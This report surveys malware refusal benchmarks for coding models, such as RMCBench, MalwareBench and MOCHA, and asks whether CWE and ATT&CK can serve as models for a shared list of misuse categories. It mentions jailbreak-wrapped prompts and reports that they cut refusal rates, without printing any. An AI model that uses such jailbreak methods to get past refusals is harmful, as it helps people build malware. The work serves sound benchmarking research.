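# CWE and ATT&CK as precedents for a shared list of malware categories in AI refusal benchmarks

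## What refusal benchmarks measure and why a shared category list is wanted

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how often an AI model declines to help. Some of these benchmarks consist of requests for malicious software, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or spyware, which secretly collects information from someone's device. Most of these malware benchmarks sort their requests into misuse categories, which label the harmful purpose or product requested. The labels differ between benchmarks, and Young and Moody (2026) found no category scheme that covers all thirteen of the malware benchmarks they reviewed in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*.

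Computer security has two public classification schemes that might serve as models for a common list. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaws in software and hardware. ATT&CK is a knowledge base of what attackers have done inside computer systems. Both are years older than the benchmarks, and neither began as a way to sort requests to an AI model.

### From a prompt to a refusal rate

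Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built RMCBench, an early benchmark of this family, from 392 repositories related to malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did, then corrected the summaries by hand. From this material they made 282 prompts that describe a malicious program in words and request the code. Some of these are wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to ignore its restrictions. Another 191 prompts contain malicious code that the model has to complete or translate into another programming language. Eleven models released between 2022 and 2024 each answered all 473 prompts, which gave 5,203 answers to judge.

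GPT-4 labelled each answer "good" if the model refused the malicious part of the request, "bad" if it supplied code or guidance, and "unclear" if the answer was blank, garbled or beside the point. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 269 answers, and their labels matched GPT-4's on 237. Most of the mismatches were answers that the researchers labelled unclear and GPT-4 labelled bad. The refusal rate, which is the percentage of good answers, averaged 28.71% over the eleven models and ranged from 2.96% to 48.84%. It was 40.36% for prompts in words and 11.52% for prompts that already contained code.

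Benchmarks score refusals differently, which can change the result. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which covers unsafe requests of all kinds, uses only two labels. An answer counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Any other answer counts as refusal, including one that begins with "Sure" and then offers nothing useful. A garbled answer therefore lowers a model's refusal rate in RMCBench but would raise it in SORRY-Bench. Chen and colleagues recorded 4.86% good answers and 10.99% unclear ones for one small model, Vicuna-7B. Counting the unclear answers as refusals would roughly triple the model's refusal rate, to about 16%.

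A model that declined every request would have a refusal rate of 100%, so a high rate is not a good result on its own. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test suite from Meta, therefore added the false refusal rate, which measures how often a model declines harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones. Young and Moody describe this measure in their review.

### Refusing malware and writing safe code

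Many tests labeled "code security" give the model an ordinary programming task, such as building a login page, and check its code for flaws an attacker could exploit. Young and Moody call this vulnerability evaluation. It does not measure refusal, and they complain that the literature routinely confuses it with refusal evaluation.

Refusal evaluation and vulnerability evaluation differ in almost everything that matters for a category list. Refusal evaluation tests whether a model complies with a user who has bad intentions. In vulnerability evaluation, the user is honest and the danger is accidental, so testers audit the code's security by scanning or running it.

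CWE labels are meant for evaluating vulnerabilities. If a login page lets a visitor inject database commands through the password field, CWE has an entry for that type of flaw, and a tester can attach it to the code. But a skilled model that complied with a request for ransomware might produce a program with no flaws, which would make it more dangerous. Ransomware is harmful because of its purpose, and CWE does not classify programs by purpose. A benchmark can therefore have CWE tags on every item without measuring whether a model refuses to write malware.

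### MITRE and its three lists

CWE and ATT&CK both come from MITRE, a nonprofit that operates federally funded research and development centres in the United States, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). MITRE also founded CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an older list on which CWE depends. CVE went online in 1999 (Beardsley, *An inside look at what makes the CVE Program tick*). A vulnerability is one instance of a flaw in a particular product, and CVE holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. Partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records, which, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, let security workers be sure they are discussing the same issue.

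CVE is growing fast. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that its partners had published over 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, with AI-assisted research speeding up discovery. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the programme, whose contract nearly ended in 2025 before a last-minute reprieve.

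CWE lists types of flaw, and CVE records are instances of those types. According to MITRE's *History*, CWE grew out of rough groupings that MITRE had made for CVE. Those groupings proved too coarse to describe what code-checking tools could find, and the first release of CWE followed in 2006. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, connects the two lists. NIST describes an enrichment process that adds CWE labels and other details to CVE records.

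ATT&CK classifies what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, such as keeping access to a machine after it restarts, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. MITRE makes ATT&CK free to everyone and describes it as a common language for defenders to discuss threats.

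One break-in can involve all three lists. The vulnerability in a particular version of a mail server has a CVE record, the type of programming mistake that caused it has a CWE entry, and the intruder's actions after getting in correspond to one or more ATT&CK techniques.

### Why the mix of categories matters

Refusal benchmarks have no shared list of malware categories, which makes their overall refusal rates hard to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 90% of requests for ransomware and 50% of requests for spyware. Benchmark A contains 80 ransomware prompts and 20 spyware prompts. The model refuses 72 and 10 of them, so its refusal rate is 82%. Benchmark B contains 20 ransomware prompts and 80 spyware prompts. The model refuses 18 and 40 of them, so its rate is 58%.

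Each total is an average of the category rates, weighted by how many prompts the benchmark's makers happened to write for each category. A reader who saw only the two totals might wrongly conclude that Benchmark B is harder or, if different laboratories had run the tests, that one of them had a safer model. If both benchmarks publish their category rates, anyone can average those rates with equal weights, which gives 70% for both.

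| Invented benchmark | Ransomware prompts (refused) | Spyware prompts (refused) | Overall refusal rate | Rate with equal category weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (90%) | 20 (50%) | 82% | 70% |
| B | 20 (90%) | 80 (50%) | 58% | 70% |
| C, same mix as B, harder wording | 20 (60%) | 80 (20%) | 28% | 40% |

As in the example, refusal rates in real benchmarks differ by category, and the mix of categories is uneven. In RMCBench, Chen and colleagues found that the models refused only 13.99% of phishing requests, about half the overall average, while requests for code that exploits vulnerabilities drew the most refusals. When Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into a single set of 44 categories, they found more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. Their own benchmark has ten prompts in each category, so it weights every category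 equally.

Equal weighting has its own weakness, because the result depends on how finely the categories are divided. If the makers of Benchmark A split spyware into keyloggers, which record what a person types, and screen recorders, and the model refuses half of each, the three categories have refusal rates of 90%, 50% and 50%. The equally weighted average drops from 70% to about 63%, although the model and the prompts haven't changed. Reweighting can make two benchmarks comparable only if they use the same categories, which is the most direct argument for a shared list.

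A shared list would still not be enough if the prompts within a category differed in difficulty. Benchmark C in the table has the same mix as Benchmark B, but its wording draws fewer refusals, and no reweighting brings its 40% back to 70%. The size of such effects is known for at least one benchmark, MalwareBench, which contains 320 malicious requests and puts each through eleven jailbreak methods. The models tested rejected 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the jailbroken versions, according to figures that Young and Moody collected. The underlying requests, and so their categories, were the same in both conditions.

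Young and Moody point out that a model that refuses 80% of the prompts in each of two benchmarks has not necessarily refused the same thing in both. MalwareBench, for example, consists of 320 requests and their jailbroken variants, while CySecBench has 12,662 prompts that language models generated across ten types of attack. They propose publishing a breakdown of every benchmark's composition, showing how many prompts are bare or jailbroken, how many are originals or paraphrases, and in what form the model receives them. Xie and colleagues instead controlled the wording themselves. They wrote all 440 of their basic prompts as plain instructions and then produced twenty variants of each, in slang, other languages, cipher and so on, so that a change in refusal can be traced to the phrasing.

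Benchmarks also differ in ways that a list of malware types would not capture. Some mix requests for working code with requests for explanations of how an attack works. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) argues that a refusal rate over such a mixture measures "an unknown construct". Young and Moody's follow-up, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), pools 6,675 prompts from eight benchmarks and relabels each one only by whether it asks for working code or an explanation.

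A shared list would at least let readers see whether two benchmarks produce different results on ransomware or merely contain different amounts of it, though it would not guarantee comparable scores. Researchers who pool prompts from several sources would not have to reconcile the labels each time, as Young and Moody had to do for their review. Xie and colleagues stress that fine-grained categories would also let the people who deploy a model pick out the risks they care about, which is useful because organisations disagree about what a model should refuse.

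### Content and institution

Whether CWE and ATT&CK are useful precedents for such a list is really two questions, and the answers may differ.

Benchmark makers might be able to use entries from CWE or ATT&CK as misuse categories. The first version of CyberSecEval, from 2023, took ten categories from ATT&CK, including persistence, lateral movement and exfiltration, and spread 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks evenly across them. Those categories may not suit other benchmarks, because people who want malware often ask for a product, such as a piece of ransomware, and a single product may carry out several of the steps that ATT&CK lists separately. CWE looks like a poorer source because it describes accidental flaws, though a request for code to exploit a known flaw does involve a weakness that could be classified under CWE.

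The other question is about the institution, meaning everything that keeps a list usable after its first publication. Somebody has to decide what gets in, write definitions that outsiders can apply, publish new versions without making the old labels meaningless, and pay for the work. Benchmark makers could copy these arrangements from MITRE without using any of its entries, but if they borrowed only ATT&CK's categories, they could end up with no way to revise them.

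CVE shows that a list can be used for years and still face questions about how it is run. Starks reports that some experts have questioned whether CISA should remain in charge of the programme, given the agency's budget cuts. One specialist in software identifiers told him that a large and growing share of new CVE records do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Refusal benchmarks have hardly begun to build comparable institutions. Of the thirteen that Young and Moody examined, four had an active public channel for raising problems, and none had stated publicly who was responsible for maintaining it.

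## How thirteen benchmarks divide up malicious code

Young and Moody searched for malware benchmarks in May 2026 because earlier surveys had mentioned the prompts only in passing. To qualify for their review, a benchmark had to measure whether coding models, or agents that write and run code, decline to produce working malicious software. Its prompts also had to be released, or at least described in enough detail for a reader to characterise them.

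The thirteen benchmarks were chosen from 30 candidates read in full, which had been narrowed from about 370 search results and references. Eight of the rejected candidates measured whether a model writes safe code, which is vulnerability evaluation. Others were general safety tests with few coding prompts, attack-method papers that released no prompts of their own, or multiple-choice tests of security knowledge.

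Twelve of the thirteen benchmarks came from the search, which closed on 6 May. Young and Moody added the last, ASTRA, four days later, after its lead author emailed them about it. Their selection was not perfectly consistent. They rejected AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, because its ten or so cybercrime prompts were too few to compare, but they kept JailbreakBench, which also contributes about ten.

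### What each scheme divides by

The most familiar way to sort malware is by type of program. For RMCBench, Chen and colleagues drew ten categories from Microsoft's classification: viruses, worms, trojan horses (programs that pose as something harmless), spyware, adware, ransomware, rootkits (which hide an intruder's presence), phishing, vulnerability exploitation and "others". They added network attacks, which weren't on Microsoft's list, after repeatedly finding them while checking their material by hand.

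*MOCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) takes thirteen categories from a 2023 survey of malware detection. Six of them are also in RMCBench. The others include keyloggers, backdoors, botnets, remote-access tools and logic bombs (code that lies dormant until something triggers it). MOCHA has no category for phishing, which RMCBench includes. Both lists contain categories that are not types of program. Phishing is a way of deceiving people, and MOCHA's "advanced persistent threat" is a kind of attacker, such as a state-backed group that stays inside a network for a long time.

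Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, sorted the requests in MalwareBench by what the user wants to achieve. Their six domains are denial of service (making a system unavailable), download and propagation, information theft, privileged access, resource abuse and system destruction. These domains contain 29 more specific functions. The team subdivided each domain only as far as seemed necessary, so denial of service has two subcategories, while parts of information theft have a third level. Experts on the team then wrote 5 to 20 requests for each of the most specific categories.

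CyberSecEval 1 sorts requests by the steps of an attack. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, took its ten categories from ATT&CK: reconnaissance, discovery, execution, privilege escalation, persistence, evasion, lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. They argued that code is neither malicious nor benign in itself, since the same script could encrypt someone's home directory for privacy or for ransom. They therefore tested how models respond to stated intent. None of the ten categories covers locking or destroying data, so a request for ransomware has no obvious place.

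*CySecBench* (2025) has ten categories based on attack type. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) names four of them as malware development, cryptographic attacks, intrusion techniques and web exploitation. Most of what RMCBench and MOCHA spread over a dozen categories could therefore fall into a single CySecBench category.

The other eight benchmarks are harder to summarise, and this account of them relies on Young and Moody's descriptions. CIRCLE tests whether a model will run code that uses up a computer's resources, with one category each for processor, memory and disk. ASTRA has 41 families of technique in two branches, one for creating or modifying malicious payloads (the part of an attack that does the damage) and one for backdoors and remote control. It is the only benchmark in the review that includes a written explanation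 of why each request is harmful. RedCode has two schemes, one for risky code that an agent is asked to run and another for malware it is asked to write.

The remaining five have no malware categories of their own. JailbreakBench follows OpenAI's usage policies, which put malware and hacking under one heading. MCGTest, a set of prompts released with a tool for watermarking malicious code, keeps the labels from its original sources. Scam2Prompt starts from the web addresses of known scams. JAWS-Bench reuses 182 prompts from RMCBench along with their categories. AdvBench, the oldest of the thirteen, has no formal category scheme.

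| Benchmark | Prompts | Categories | What the categories describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520, of which 129 ask for code | None | – |
| CyberSecEval 1 | 1,000 | 10 | Step in an attack |
| RMCBench | 473 | 11 | Mostly type of program |
| RedCode | 4,050 test cases and 160 prompts | 25 types in 8 domains; 8 malware families | Risky operation; type of program |
| MCGTest | 406 | Labels from original sources | Function of the malware |
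| JailbreakBench | 100, of which about 10 concern malware | 10, of which 1 is relevant | Rule in a usage policy |
| CySecBench | 12,662 | 10 | Type of attack |
| MalwareBench | 320, each in 11 jailbroken versions | 6 domains, 29 functions | What the user wants to achieve |
| CIRCLE | 1,260 | 3 | Resource used up |
| MOCHA | About 10,500 | 13 | Mostly type of program |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 41 families in 2 branches | Technique |
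| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 | None | – |
| JAWS-Bench | 464 | RMCBench's 11, for part of the set | Mostly type of program |

CyberSecEval has had three releases, which the review counts as one benchmark. The table shows only the first.

### One request, several labels

Young and Moody conclude that none of these schemes maps cleanly onto another. For example, a program that records what a victim types and sends it to an attacker is a keylogger in MOCHA and information theft in MalwareBench. RMCBench has no keylogger category, so a request for this program would probably count as spyware. In CyberSecEval 1 the request could be collection or exfiltration, depending on which half of it the labeller considers more important. A list of synonyms can't translate between these labels, because some describe the program, some the harm and some a step in the attack.

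Categories also overlap within a single scheme. In MOCHA, Zhou and colleagues used short phrases as seeds for each category's prompts, and data theft appears in the phrases for spyware, ransomware, keyloggers and botnets. The trojan category includes a phrase about disguised backdoors, even though backdoors have their own category.

The mismatch also makes results harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues ran nine small open models on MOCHA and on coding prompts from four older benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, refused 97.2% of the AdvBench prompts and 12.9% of the RMCBench prompts. The two sets differ in wording and form as well as in the malware they ask for. AdvBench has no categories, so nobody can compare refusal rates for the same type of malware to see how much of the gap remains.

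Li and colleagues' results show how much the weighting of categories can matter. They tested 29 models, the newest from early 2025. On average, the models refused about 71% of the jailbroken requests for denial of service but only 38% of those for information theft. The average refusal rate is 49.65% if every prompt counts equally and 56.25% if each of the six domains counts equally. Both averages are in the paper's tables, but its abstract gives 39.92%.

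The two averages differ because the requests are unevenly spread across the domains. Based on the published rates, information theft and system destruction make up about two-thirds of the 320 original requests, and the models refused requests in these two domains less often than in the other four.

### Merging the schemes into 22 categories

To see which kinds of malware the benchmarks cover, Young and Moody pooled the benchmarks' categories and merged those they considered near-synonyms. Trojans, backdoors and remote-access tools became one category, and keyloggers went into spyware. This left 22 categories. Young and Moody then estimated how many prompts each benchmark has in each one.

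Some benchmarks publish counts by type of malware. RedCode, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and CIRCLE do not, so Young and Moody assumed their prompts were spread evenly across categories. That is a strong assumption for a benchmark like AdvBench, which has no formal categories. Someone had to decide which categories its prompts belong to before dividing the prompts among them.

If a prompt could fit two of the 22 categories, Young and Moody went by the label its original makers had given it. They did not reread and relabel the prompts, so a prompt's source can determine its category. The merged list has one category for spyware and keyloggers and another for information theft and exfiltration. The request for a program that records typing would probably end up in the first if it came from MOCHA and in the second if it came from MalwareBench. A count of spyware prompts across all the benchmarks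 would then miss some of them.

Merging categories also loses detail. MOCHA labels trojans, backdoors and remote-access tools separately, so a reader can see whether a model treats them differently and can still combine them into a single figure. If a benchmark used only the merged category, readers could not separate the results. This is a reason for a shared schema to keep narrow categories under the broad ones, as MalwareBench does.

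More seriously, the merged list still mixes different ways of dividing malware. Ransomware is a kind of program, firmware (the software built into a device) is a target, persistence is a step in an attack, and the supply chain is a route into a victim's systems. A request for ransomware that spreads through a software supplier fits two of these categories. Another category, cryptographic-implementation bugs, is a type of flaw and sounds more like a CWE entry than a form of misuse.

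### What the benchmarks cover

Six of the 22 categories appear in at least seven benchmarks each:

- trojans, remote-access tools and backdoors
- information theft and exfiltration
- network attacks
- spyware and keyloggers
- ransomware and cryptominers, which use a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency
- phishing and credential theft

Web application attacks and denial of service are also well represented, although most of the denial-of-service prompts come from CySecBench and CIRCLE. Young and Moody think the popular categories are common because public threat reports describe them well, CWE and ATT&CK make it easy to come up with examples, and a user can ask for them in one plain sentence.

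Some categories have little coverage. Firmware attacks have about 50 prompts, all from ASTRA. Hardware and side-channel attacks, which exploit the physical behaviour of a machine, have about 400 prompts in CySecBench and 40 in ASTRA. Attacks on internet-connected devices appear only in those two benchmarks, and supply-chain attacks only in RedCode and ASTRA. Persistence appears in five benchmarks but is a small part of each. The map had no firmware prompts before ASTRA's author got in touch, so a single benchmark can change which categories seem to be missing from the field.

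Some categories may have few prompts because they don't suit a benchmark's format. Young and Moody point out that attacking firmware usually requires a copy of the device's software and special testing tools, so a single written request is an unnatural way to ask for help with it. They suggest that tests in which a model works through many steps would suit such attacks better. A shared list would therefore need to separate categories that benchmark makers have neglected from those that don't work in a given format. Otherwise, makers might add artificial prompts just to fill out the latter.

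Young and Moody warn that the map is qualitative and the counts are approximate. About 1,200 of the phishing prompts come from Scam2Prompt, where one automated process generated them all. JAWS-Bench took its 182 written prompts from RMCBench, and JailbreakBench took some of its items from AdvBench, so a category that appears in seven benchmarks may have fewer than seven independent sets of prompts. The map is good enough to show that ransomware is common and firmware is rare, but it would be a poor basis for weighting refusal rates.

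### Errors in the reconciliation

The review contains several inconsistencies, some of which concern the categories. Young and Moody list ten categories derived from ATT&CK when they describe CyberSecEval 1, as Bhatt and colleagues do in the original paper, but they mention only eight when they explain how they merged the schemes. The number may have come from CyberSecEval 3, which covers eight categories of risk. The wording doesn't make clear whether this is just a slip, which would leave the map unaffected, or whether they merged only eight, in which case two ATT&CK categories are missing from it.

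The review's account of RMCBench has a similar problem. In one place it describes the benchmark's categories as implied by how the prompts cluster, but its comparison table lists all eleven by name. The table is right, because Chen and colleagues name the categories in their paper.

Researchers also disagree about how many prompts belong in the comparison. Young and Moody count 129 requests for code in AdvBench, a figure from their own separate prompt bank, while Zhou and colleagues count 36. Both could be right, since the count depends on what qualifies as a request for code. But any average weighted by the number of prompts would give AdvBench more than three times as much weight under the first count as under the second.

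The review's other errors are unrelated to categories. One figure's heading refers to twelve benchmarks, possibly because it predates ASTRA's inclusion. The review also states that no benchmark restricts access to its prompts, although it describes MOCHA's release as gated.

Both reviewers independently extracted the main facts about every benchmark, including its categories, and then settled their differences, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. The material is confusing. For instance, the name CyberSecEval covers three releases with different sets of tests, and a reader who sees a number has to work out which release it belongs to. Fixed identifiers and version numbers would remove this doubt, but they would not settle what counts as a request for code.

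### The proposed standard

Young and Moody offer the 22 categories as a candidate standard for the field, "to be debated and revised rather than imposed". They argue that such a list is valuable because people share it, and that any one author's preferred level of detail matters little. They think the main obstacle to this and their other recommendations is coordination, since none requires a technical breakthrough.

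The proposal is far from a working schema. The review names the categories but does not define them, and its only rule for a prompt that fits two categories is to keep the original label. That rule works for a survey of existing benchmarks but not for a new benchmark, whose prompts have no earlier labels.

Young and Moody don't say who would maintain the list, either. They recommend that each benchmark have a stable, versioned format and a maintenance contact, and they plan to update the review every 12 to 18 months. They also suggest a community-run registry to add new benchmarks as they appear, though that alone would not keep the 22 categories up to date.

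## Weaknesses: how CWE defines, relates and maps its entries

CWE contains 956 types of weakness, each with a number, name and definition. Its builders, much like Young and Moody, started with several existing schemes that divided the same material in different ways. They took about three years to turn these into a first official version, and they are still revising the list.

### From examples to a shared list

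MITRE's rough groupings for CVE included buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a malicious script into a web page that other people view. Martin, Barnum and Christey explain in *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* that each grouping covered many variants, all of which a tool that checks code has to find.

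In 2005, Steve Christey of MITRE compiled the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, or PLOVER. According to MITRE, it contains more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, covering 290 types of weakness. Christey started from the individual cases, described the types, and then gathered them into 28 broader groups. Earlier schemes had mostly started from theory and lacked the detail found in real products. In *PLOVER* (2006), Christey calls the list a working document and warns that he had not closely compared it with those earlier schemes.

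One of PLOVER's 28 groups was malicious code embedded in products. CWE still has entries for this, including "Logic/Time Bomb" (CWE-511) and "Spyware" (CWE-512), which sound just like misuse categories. But under PLOVER's heading, the malicious code is a flaw in a product, while a request to write spyware comes from someone who wants the code written, before there is any product to inspect.

MITRE then combined PLOVER with other lists. According to Martin and colleagues, PLOVER supplied about 300 concepts. More than 90 came from CLASP, a secure development method from the company Secure Software, and over 110 from Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a taxonomy from Fortify, which made code-checking tools. Thirteen other public sources went into the first draft, which had almost 500 weaknesses. MITRE (2007) dates that draft to March 2006.

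Sixteen organisations, including several makers of code-checking tools, also agreed to contribute their private knowledge. They signed non-disclosure agreements that let MITRE publish the merged collection. Benchmark makers who prefer not to release their prompts could pool their category definitions in a similar way.

Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2008, after nine drafts. MITRE's *News & Events* (2008) lists 39 new entries and changes to every existing one.

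### When the sources disagreed

Early drafts of CWE arranged all entries in a single tree. In *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (2008), Christey describes how many people took turns maintaining it and classified entries inconsistently. For example, the "Web Problems" category included HTTP request smuggling (an attack that exploits differences in how two servers parse the same message) but not cross-site scripting.

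The team's main solution was to stop looking for one correct arrangement. Version 1.0 offered several views, each organising CWE entries for a particular audience. Seven Pernicious Kingdoms had its own view. The development view, for programmers and toolmakers, borrowed its upper levels from older taxonomies. The team built the research view from scratch, based on what the software does wrong and to which resource.

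The views differ, for instance, on SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into a program's input. Fortify's taxonomy and the development view both place it under input validation. For the research view, Christey and his colleagues decided that checking input is a safeguard. They treated a missing check as a separate mistake that can lead to SQL injection, and linked the two as steps in a chain. SQL injection is CWE-89 in both views, so people who disagree about where it belongs can still use the same label.

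The team could settle other conflicts only by changing the entries. Many names came from the source taxonomies and were misleading out of context. "Often Misused: Authentication" sounded as if it covered everything to do with logging in, but the entry covered only one function, getlogin(). Christey found that people sometimes chose an entry by its name alone, even when its description clearly ruled it out. The team renamed entries with misleading names and kept the old names on record.

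The team also found duplicates. Two entries in distant parts of the tree both described text that lacks a proper end marker, and nobody noticed until the team sorted entries by behaviour and resource, which put the two in the same place. When the team could not resolve a case, it left the entry with more than one parent. For example, the entry for a Java clean-up method that leaves out a required step sits under both "Failure to Follow Specification" and "Improper Resource Shutdown or Release".

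In *A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (2008), Christey rates CWE's two main views against qualities that earlier writers wanted in a taxonomy. He rates the research view as repeatable, meaning that people with equal expertise would choose the same entry, but not as accepted, because developers would find it unintuitive. He rates the development view as accepted, because it is familiar, but not as repeatable, because it has so many categories that two people can follow different paths to different entries.

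Christey's evidence for repeatability is weak. He reports that pairs of CWE team members often classified an issue the same way, but he gives no rate of agreement, and the team members had built the view themselves. The team also hadn't eliminated overlap, since entries in the research view had 1.2 parents on average and as many as three. Young and Moody's 22 malware categories are closer to the development view because their headings are familiar and overlap.

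### Four levels of detail

CWE has four levels of abstraction. The definitions below follow MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities*.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract kind of weakness | CWE-693, protection mechanism failure |
| Class | Very abstract, usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-20, improper input validation |
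| Base | Detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw | CWE-1284, improper validation of a quantity in the input |
| Variant | Tied to a certain type of product, usually to a language or technology | CWE-129, improper validation of an array index |

An array index is a number that picks out one item in a stored series. If a program accepts any index a user sends, it may read or change memory outside the series.

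MITRE also describes the three lower levels by how many of five dimensions (behaviour, property, resource, technology and language) an entry specifies. A class typically specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. These ranges overlap, so someone has to decide whether an entry with two dimensions is a class or a base. In 2008 the levels had no formal definitions, and Christey admitted to some inconsistencies.

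CWE's levels could be useful for malware too. "Spyware" is roughly as broad as a CWE class, "keylogger" is narrower, and "keylogger for Android phones" is narrower still. Benchmarks that used different levels could then be compared at the broadest level they share, as long as every narrow category had a definite parent.

Some vulnerabilities involve several weaknesses. CWE calls a set of weaknesses a chain if one leads to the next, and a composite if all of them must be present together. Cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, is a composite with its own entry.

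### Views and categories

CWE has gained many more views since 2008. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* describes five of them. The research view contains every weakness and starts from ten pillars. The development view has about 400 weaknesses and is only two levels deep, so that programmers can navigate it easily. The other three views cover about 100 hardware weaknesses, about 130 weaknesses that are common in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and every weakness sorted into 22 categories for studying trends.

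A CWE category is a collection of weaknesses with something in common. It is not itself a weakness, and MITRE's rule is never to map a vulnerability to a category. A search for "xss" (cross-site scripting) returns both CWE-79, the weakness, and CWE-725, a category, but only CWE-79 is a valid label. Users also kept confusing categories with classes, so MITRE renamed categories "groupings" in 2026.

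The misuse categories in refusal benchmarks correspond to CWE's weaknesses, not its categories, because researchers assign prompts to them. If the entries in a shared schema were narrow enough, views could settle some of the differences between benchmarks. One researcher could arrange the entries by type of program and another by step in an attack, without relabelling any prompts. Broad entries would not allow this, because a prompt labelled only "ransomware" could be about encrypting files or about spreading to other machines, and rearranging the list would not show which.

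### Mapping one vulnerability

To map a vulnerability to CWE, an analyst has to identify the underlying mistake. CVE descriptions often emphasise the result of an attack ("gain privileges") or who can carry it out ("unauthenticated remote attacker") instead. MITRE tells analysts to look for phrases that describe what is wrong with the product, such as "missing authentication" or "improper bounds check".

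One of the cases in MITRE's *Mapping Examples* involves a product that uses numbers to identify files. The analyst reaches the answer in several steps:

1. A reference says that it is easy to list all the identifiers that might exist. This sounds like an insecure direct object reference, a flaw that lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request.
2. A keyword search for that term leads to CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. The key in this case is the file's identifier.
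3. The analyst asks why the identifiers are so easy to list and finds that they are consecutive numbers. A search for "predictable" leads to CWE-340, which covers predictable identifiers.
4. The product turns out to have two faults. It does not check whether a user is allowed to open a file, which is CWE-862, missing authorization, and its identifiers are easy to guess. The record can therefore have both CWE-862 and CWE-340.

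MITRE notes that the candidate entries changed at each step as more details came in, and that the analyst already had to know the term "insecure direct object reference". An analyst who stopped after the first search would have chosen CWE-639, a reasonable but different answer. In its *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips*, MITRE advises analysts to check each mapping with a teammate who has different skills and experience.

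Someone labelling a prompt in a refusal benchmark usually has only the text, with no further references to consult. This makes the work quicker, but there may be no way to settle an ambiguity.

### Mapping labels and CWE-20

Every CWE entry has a mapping label showing whether analysts may assign vulnerabilities to it. They may use "allowed" entries, though some require a careful reading of the entry's mapping notes first. They should not use "discouraged" entries and must not use "prohibited" ones. Views also have CWE numbers, so they need labels too. For example, CWE-1003, the simplified view for the NVD, is labeled "prohibited".

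The labels support a general preference for specific entries. MITRE wants analysts to use base and variant entries whenever possible, and a class only if nothing more specific is accurate. Pillars are rarely useful.

One well-known discouraged entry, CWE-20 (improper input validation), covers any product that fails to check whether its input has the properties needed to process it safely. Many attacks arrive as input, so an analyst who knows little about a vulnerability can often make a case for CWE-20. The label would be hard to call wrong, but a developer could not tell from it whether to fix the database queries, the memory handling or something else. CWE has narrower entries for many of these cases, such as CWE-129 for array indexes. The research view also treats a missing check as a cause of SQL injection, so labelling an SQL injection flaw CWE-20 would record a cause but not the flaw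 itself.

CySecBench's "malware development" category has the same fault. A shared schema could keep such a heading for navigation but prohibit its use as a label.

### How well CWE fitted other lists in 2008

MITRE tested CWE version 1.0 against 573 items from three outside collections, two from commercial code-checking tools and one from a reference work on secure programming (Loveless, 2008, *CWE Mapping Analysis*). For each item, Loveless and the CWE team looked for the most appropriate CWE entry and recorded how well it fitted. Some items already had CWE numbers from their owners, which the team used as guidance but did not assume were correct.

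Fewer than half of the items matched an entry exactly, according to the figures in *CWE Mapping Analysis*.

| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 262 | 45.7% |
| Nearest entry is more general or more specific | 85 | 14.8% |
| No entry, though CWE should have one | 58 | 10.1% |
| Arguably outside CWE's scope | 57 | 9.9% |
| Partial match | 40 | 7.0% |
| Several entries are defensible | 27 | 4.7% |
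| Item has too little detail | 25 | 4.4% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |
| CWE entry is poorly written | 6 | 1.0% |
| Item is poorly written | 6 | 1.0% |

Excluding the 57 items that arguably did not belong in CWE raises the share of exact matches to about 51%. That is modest for a list that had incorporated so many other lists, although a close but inexact match could still be useful. For example, one tool checked for three specific Java errors that CWE covered only with a general entry.

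The 27 items with several defensible entries caused more discussion than any other group, and the team kept changing its mind about them. One was a "double unlock", in which a program releases the same lock twice. An analyst could see this as an improper release of a resource, insufficient locking, or an operation performed too many times, and CWE had an entry for each.

The exercise tested whether CWE had suitable entries. It did not measure rater agreement, since the team settled on its answers together. It was useful because each kind of misfit called for a different repair. Missing entries had to be written, vague ones clarified, and some of the outside lists needed work too. Loveless found, for instance, that CWE barely covered insufficient logging, which now has its own entry, CWE-778. Young and Moody's merger of the malware categories had no comparable step because they did not reread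 the prompts.

### How accurate the labels are now

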